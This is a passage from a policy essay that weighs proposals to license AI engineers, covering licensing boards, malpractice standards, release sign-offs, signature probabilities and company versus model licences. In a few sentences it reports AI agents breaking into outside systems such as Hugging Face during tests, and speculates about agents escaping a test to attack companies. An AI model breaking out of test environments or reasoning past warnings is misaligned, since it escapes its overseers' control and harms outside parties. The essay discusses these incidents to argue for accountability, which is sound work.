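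Sharma argues that the law should act earlier, on the engineers whose decisions shape a system before anyone else sees it. Sharma's evidence that this can work comes largely from accounting and medicine. American doctors of the mid-1800s were badly trained, and patients sued them in large numbers. Licences, longer degrees and common standards then raised the quality of care.

The steps about customers and courts are persuasive, and resemble the case for licensing the engineer who builds a dam above a town. The first step is weaker for frontier models. A competent examiner would probably have failed some of the people who made the Covid tools. But when a frontier model reasons its way past a warning sign, its developers may have broken no known rule of good practice, because nobody yet knows how to prevent this. The medical history also supports licensing less than Sharma suggests. After most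 states had licensed doctors, mothers attended by a doctor still died more often than those attended by a trained midwife.

### How the licence would work

A federal board would grant the licences, because AI products cross state lines. Its first job would be to define AI engineering. Training a model would count, but Sharma leaves the board to decide whether collecting the data or testing the model would too. The board could later create different grades of licence, as states did when they let nurse practitioners do some of a doctor's work. Sharma also wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses on safety, security and ethics, which few degrees now have.

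Academic researchers and open-source volunteers would not need a licence, since they don't sell anything to the public. Sharma compares them to scientists who study new treatments but do not see patients. This exception could be large. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Claude models also entered outside systems during tests. If the board treated such work as research, the exception would leave out many of the people who do the most dangerous work, as the industrial exemption did in engineering.

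Sharma's model for the standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and taking public comments. Sharma wants AI standards to be just as detailed and finds the existing ones "threadbare" by comparison. But six years is a long time in AI, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

Colleagues or members of the public could complain to the board about an engineer who, for example, never checked the training data for private information. The board would investigate, hold a hearing if the case was serious enough, and allow an appeal. Penalties would range from a fine or extra training to loss of the licence. Sharma also proposes that whoever gives a product final approval be responsible for all of it, from the data to the safety tests. She takes this rule from the Hyatt Regency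 case.

People harmed by a product could sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with the engineer or the company. The court would judge the engineer by the profession's customary care, so other AI engineers would testify about what competent practice required. Sharma presents this as a benefit to engineers, since a jury could not hold them liable for a reasonable decision merely because it turned out badly. Employers would probably pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give them a reason not to push engineers into unsafe work. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, victims could more easily find where the mistake happened.

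### Support from engineers and programmers

The National Society of Professional Engineers similarly argues in a position statement that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed professional engineers. It also calls for upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the first release, which is sensible for products that change every few weeks.

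NSPE's members already hold the licence it would like to extend, so they would gain influence if it were extended. The statement also does not specify what exam an AI engineer would take. The national software exam ended in 2019 for lack of candidates, and the remaining exams would be a poor test of whether someone can train a safe model.

BCS, the British professional body for computing, has made a more modest proposal. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026 that AI had reached the point at which medicine, law and engineering had come to need qualifications and oversight. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Logan was talking mainly about assurance. BCS leads the consortium that the British government set up to develop assurance into a profession.

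Logan also cited a survey of BCS members in which four out of five wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. This is a change from 1999, when ACM came out against licensing. But members who want certification may not want a law that stops uncertified colleagues from working.

*AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (Jonathan Bellack, 2026) bases its case for certification on how AI is changing programmers' careers. Junior programmers used to learn by fixing small bugs before taking on larger tasks. Companies now give much of that beginners' work to AI. Bellack asks where companies will find experienced engineers in twenty years if they stop hiring beginners.

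Bellack's answer is that software engineers could train as architects do, learning to write specifications for AI agents and check the results. Young architects start with analysis and drawings rather than laying bricks, work under a licensed architect who reviews what they do, and take a six-part exam, usually more than ten years after starting university. A licence would matter more for software engineers than before, because a careless beginner with a team of agents can do far more damage than one who writes code by hand.

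This is a good argument for training, and it removes one old objection to a software licence. When large teams wrote programs, it was hard to say who was responsible, but one engineer may now direct the whole job. However, the comparison with architects leaves out building codes and city inspectors, which can catch an architect's mistakes and have no equivalent for most software.

### What would an exam test?

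In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but doubted that it was feasible. One of his readers, Petri Aukia, argued that licensing works once a field moves fairly slowly and agrees on good practice, but that in a faster field examiners would test skills people no longer use. In 2002, ACM's task force made a similar argument about software.

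*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, replies that standards can start out crude, because even a basic rule could stop people who build models without understanding the statistics. This is right about a small company selling a hiring tool, but the argument is much weaker for a frontier developer, whose staff know the statistics very well and still cannot say for certain what their model will do.

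In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, also questions whether customary care suits AI at all. He thinks courts should treat an occupation as a profession only if the field is an inexact art that requires its members to rely on personal judgment, their judgments carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society depends on the service.

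AI work clearly carries risk, but it is less certain that it depends on personal judgment. Developers choose the algorithm, its settings and the data, but they often reuse other people's choices, and Choi expects experts on deep learning to agree more than experts on ordinary software do. In 2024 he also thought society could still manage without AI. He therefore favoured strict liability for the time being, under which developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they had been. Later, courts could apply a customary care standard where experts disagree and ordinary negligence where they agree.

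Sharma replies that a young field without settled standards especially needs to become a profession, because the process would force it to mature. That answers only part of Choi's argument, since he also thinks AI experts may come to agree so closely that they won't need the special protection of customary care. His remark about society managing without AI now seems less convincing, because Bellack describes an industry that is already reorganising itself around AI programming.

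The choice of test affects who wins in court. A review of Choi's article on the legal website Jotwell points out that principles of AI ethics could acquire legal force if the profession sets the standard. If a jury decides what was reasonable, developers may face a much greater risk of losing. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to prefer the profession's customary standard, and third parties have a reason to worry about it. If every frontier developer releases models that nobody can fully test, an engineer who does the same has followed the custom. Missouri avoided this problem in the Hyatt case because a statute overrode the custom. An AI licensing law would need to override custom wherever the whole industry's practice is unsafe.

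### The company decides, and there are few companies

Executives make many of the most important decisions in AI, including whether to train a larger model, how many weeks to spend testing it, and whether to release it before a competitor does. These are not engineering decisions in the usual sense, so engineers can do flawless work on a model that the company should never have trained.

Sharma answers in the 2023 article that executives depend on engineers to tell them what is possible. A hospital's managers set the budget, but they cannot order a doctor to see so many patients that the doctor commits malpractice. A licensed AI engineer could refuse in the same way, and a company that overruled the engineer would risk liability.

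The comparison between AI engineers and doctors works only if the law requires an engineer's signature before a company can release a model. Otherwise, an AI company could release a model against its engineers' advice, whereas a hospital cannot treat patients without doctors. Even with a signature requirement, a standard for engineers would have to cover decisions about schedules and budgets, or executives could leave too little time for proper tests.

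Sharma also expects the licence to make engineers less dependent on their employers, because they could keep it when they left a large company and use it to convince investors and clients. But going independent would be difficult at the frontier. She herself cites estimates that training one system cost about $4 million and might cost up to $500 million within ten years. A doctor who quits a hospital can open a practice, but an engineer who leaves a frontier developer needs either a great deal of money or a job at one of its few competitors. A licence would therefore protect AI engineers from their employers less than it protects doctors.

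### Work that moves abroad

A strict American licence might push developers to train their models in countries that don't require one. Copies of a model can also spread online, where nobody would know whether its developers were licensed. Engineering boards already have trouble with people outside their jurisdiction. In *ATTN*, the Maryland Board for Professional Engineers warned that someone traced to Bangladesh had misused three engineers' seals for freelance jobs sold through a website.

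Part of the answer is to regulate sales instead of where the work is done, as David Parnas proposed for software. A foreign company would need a licensed engineer to sell to American hospitals, just as a foreign drug company needs American approval to sell its drugs in the United States. Companies would often comply to keep such a large market.

This would not help with a dangerous model that nobody sells in the United States. If a foreign developer's agents escape from a test, they can attack an American company even if the developer has no American customers. A national licence would reduce that risk only from the developers it covers, and other countries would have to adopt similar rules.

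### Who would control the board?

Sharma takes seriously the charge that professions protect themselves, and identifies three ways they do it: weakening the standard of care, failing to enforce it, and keeping newcomers out. Her remedies include a well-funded board, open disciplinary proceedings, members from outside the profession, and at least as much representation for non-practising AI engineers as for practising ones. Another agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. She would also keep the details out of statutes, because when legislatures wrote medical guidelines into law, doctors were left with outdated rules.

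These are better safeguards than most state boards have, but it is difficult to find enough experts who do not depend on the industry. Sharma reports that in 2011 about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into universities, but by 2021 more than twice as many did. Even a non-practising engineer may own shares in a former employer or hope to work there again.

Sharma also relies partly on antitrust law as a safeguard, but this may not work at the federal level. The North Carolina dental case was about a state board. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the US Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was not subject to the antitrust laws, and a federal licensing board could well have the same protection.

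Sharma writes that if AI engineers concluded that publishing powerful models for anyone to download was against the public interest, their profession could forbid it, and Meta could not make its employees do it. The engineers might be right about the danger, but the ban would also help every company that sells access to a closed model, and many of the engineers voting for it would work for those companies. NSPE likewise defended its ban on price competition as a safety measure.

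### Code as speech

American courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A law requiring a licence to publish AI research, or perhaps to post code for others to study, would therefore face a serious challenge.

Engineering boards have recently lost cases in which they tried to control what people say. Mats Järlström won in Oregon, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled that Charles Marohn, founder of the planning group Strong Towns, could call himself a professional engineer despite the objections of Minnesota's licensing board, according to News From The States' *Judge rules Strong Town's Charles Marohn can legally call himself a professional* (2026).

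States have had more success regulating paid work. In 2024 a federal appeals court let North Carolina require a drone operator to have a surveyor's licence to sell maps with measurements, although a map is a kind of speech. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably license the people who train and operate a commercial model. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is harder to classify, because the weights convey some information to researchers but are mainly used to run the model.

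Sharma's exception for research would make her proposal easier to defend in court, but it might also exempt the tests in which models have already broken into other people's systems. A law could avoid some of this conflict by covering the operation of dangerous models but not papers or lectures.

### Sealing work that AI produced

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which raises the question of who could be in responsible charge of it. Engineering boards have begun to face a similar problem because engineers use AI to draft reports and designs.

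Engineering licensing bodies have so far held that AI does not change the engineer's responsibility. NCEES adopted a position in 2025 under which engineers keep "ultimate responsibility" for decisions and must check AI results independently before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this position to its licence holders in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not yet law in Idaho. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors decided that its existing rules were adequate and wrote no new opinion.

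Alberta's regulator, APEGA, goes a little further. Its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) requires engineers who use AI to check its results as they would check results from a calculator or lookup table. Licensed engineers who develop AI products must also validate and authenticate them, and APEGA will investigate complaints about that work. So a few AI developers in Alberta already have roughly the duty that Sharma wants, but only because they chose to become licensed engineers.

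In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), NSPE's ethics board considered a hypothetical environmental engineer who used AI to write a report and generate design documents. The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the design documents only a quick look. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted the use of AI for both tasks but concluded that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the designs. NSPE's definition requires an engineer to take part from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

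The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors sets the strictest test. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to control the input data and to be able to reproduce the result without any AI. That is reasonable for a drainage plan but close to impossible for a large program. If an engineer can carefully read 500 lines of code an hour, a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and AI agents would have rewritten much of the code by then.

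A second AI could check the first one's work, but it may make the same kinds of mistakes. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) describes a patent attorney who had one AI tool draft arguments about the meaning of a patent and another review them, but erroneous citations still reached the court. Leveson had noticed a similar weakness in aircraft software in which several programs vote on the right answer.

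A licensed profession can at least punish the person who signs. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months for a brief containing material an AI had made up, and for false statements about how he had used AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals, in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), then imposed the same suspension in the immigration courts. But anyone can check that a cited case exists, and no equally simple check would show that a million lines of code are safe. Threatening engineers with punishment does not make them able to find the errors.

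The engineer might instead specify what the code must never do, choose the tests, run them on separate equipment and investigate any failures. That is closer to how an engineer relies on a steel mill's test results without making the steel, but it would still be looser control than the boards now require.

### Approving a release

If the law required a licensed engineer to approve the release of a frontier model, what would that engineer be certifying?

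A licensed engineer can't honestly certify that a model is safe. METR judged Anthropic's own risk report far from adequate to support such a claim. An engineer required to certify safety would have to either guess or never approve a model.

A narrower statement would be more useful. The engineer might certify that:

- the approval covers one identified version of the model with a particular set of safeguards
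- qualified people carried out every required test, on systems they had confirmed were isolated
- the results fell within limits that somebody had set before the tests began
- the company has investigated every known incident, and the report lists the questions that remain open

The hard part of licensing is setting the limits that an engineer would certify a model against. For most frontier models, the closest equivalent to the boiler code is the developer's own safety framework. The engineer would therefore be certifying that the company had followed its own rules, and the company could rewrite any rule its model was about to fail. For certification to show much more than that, an outside body would have to set at least the minimum tests and limits.

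The engineer would also need to have taken part long before the release. A motion in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would define a seal as representing that the engineer is in "responsible control" of the sealed document. An engineer who receives only a finished model and its test results has little control over either. Some of the worst incidents so far happened during testing, so a single approval at release would come too late to prevent incidents like these. The law would also need to require earlier approvals, such as before the company gives a new model internet access or lets it work unsupervised on the company's own systems.

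Licensing would also need to address changes after release. The same NCEES document includes a rule that a digital signature must become invalid if anyone alters the signed file. A similar rule for AI would require a new approval for each significant update. Requiring one for every small correction would probably make the signature a formality.

### Fifty engineers and one signature

Now suppose the model has failed an important test and the company wants to release it anyway. It employs 50 licensed engineers, and any one of them may sign. Each would refuse with probability 0.9, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, but a 90% chance of refusing a powerful employer is fairly heroic. The chance that all 50 refuse is 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times, so the chance that at least one signs is:

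1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 1 − 0.005 = 0.995

On average, five of the 50 engineers would be willing to sign, and the company gets its signature about 99.5% of the time. Even if each engineer refused with probability 0.99, the company would still succeed about 39% of the time. Requiring two signatures instead of one would only reduce the company's chance of success to about 97% at the original refusal rate.

Real engineers at one company do not decide independently. They see the same evidence, talk to one another and depend on the same managers for their pay. If they all made the same choice, the company would get its signature only 10% of the time. The real chance is probably between 10% and 99.5%. A few public refusals might encourage others to refuse, or a few dismissals might frighten them into signing. The company also knows its staff and would not ask them at random. Morton Thiokol had to ask only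 two people before one signed the recommendation to launch *Challenger*.

If a shared and enforceable rule plainly forbids anyone to approve a model that has failed a particular test, 50 engineers no longer have to judge separately how bad the failure is. Anyone who approves the model anyway risks losing the right to work for any developer, as well as the goodwill of colleagues. Engineers then tend to refuse together, as the public needs them to.

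The law could also stop the company from asking one engineer after another until one signs. It could require the company to name one engineer in advance as responsible for the release, which would lower the chance of a signature in this example to 10%. If the company replaced that engineer, it would have to tell the board why, and the successor would have to read the first engineer's objections before signing. This rule would protect the public, unlike the civil engineers' loosely similar 1914 rule about reviewing a colleague's work, which protected engineers from one another.

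A drawback of acting together is that a mistaken rule leads every engineer to the same error. If the required test misses a danger, 50 engineers may approve the model believing they have done their duty. The standard therefore needs to let one engineer stop a release for a reason it did not anticipate, at least until someone outside the company has investigated.

The same arithmetic applies to companies. If five developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous kind of model, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. Similarly, James Watt refused to build high-pressure engines, but once his patent expired, his refusal no longer prevented others from building them.

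### Licensing people, companies or models

A government could instead license the companies that train frontier models, or require a licence for each model. Sharma opposes relying on either. She argues that the cost of a company licence would fall hardest on small competitors, and that talented people would have to gather at the large companies that already held one. She notes that some AI companies have supported a licensing agency, perhaps for that reason. She thinks checking a finished model comes too late, because inspectors cannot easily see inside it or undo what they find.

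| Licence for | What the authority could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual engineers | Bar a careless engineer from working for any developer | The company may find someone else to sign |
| Companies | Stop a developer from training or releasing any frontier model | Compliance costs can protect large companies from new competitors |
| Models | Keep one model off the market until it passes | No agreed test yet, and harm can occur before release |

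The worry that licensing would hurt small competitors is a good reason not to make every AI start-up get a company licence. It is a much weaker reason not to license frontier developers, because the cost of computing already keeps almost everyone else out. A law can also exempt small companies from its heaviest duties, as California's does.

Company licences fit the way frontier AI decisions are made better than individual ones do, because the company chooses how much to spend on security, when to stop testing and whether to release. It also has more money to pay for any harm. After the gas explosions in Massachusetts and the 737 MAX crashes, the authorities punished companies much more heavily than engineers. An individual licence adds a person inside the company who has a duty to look for problems, a legal reason to refuse, and something to lose by staying quiet.

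The three can work together, as permits for firms and licences for engineers already do in British Columbia. An AI law could make a developer's licence depend on naming a qualified engineer for each frontier model and giving that engineer enough time, staff and access to do the job. If executives released the model over the engineer's written refusal, the government could suspend the developer's licence, even if they had found somebody else to sign.
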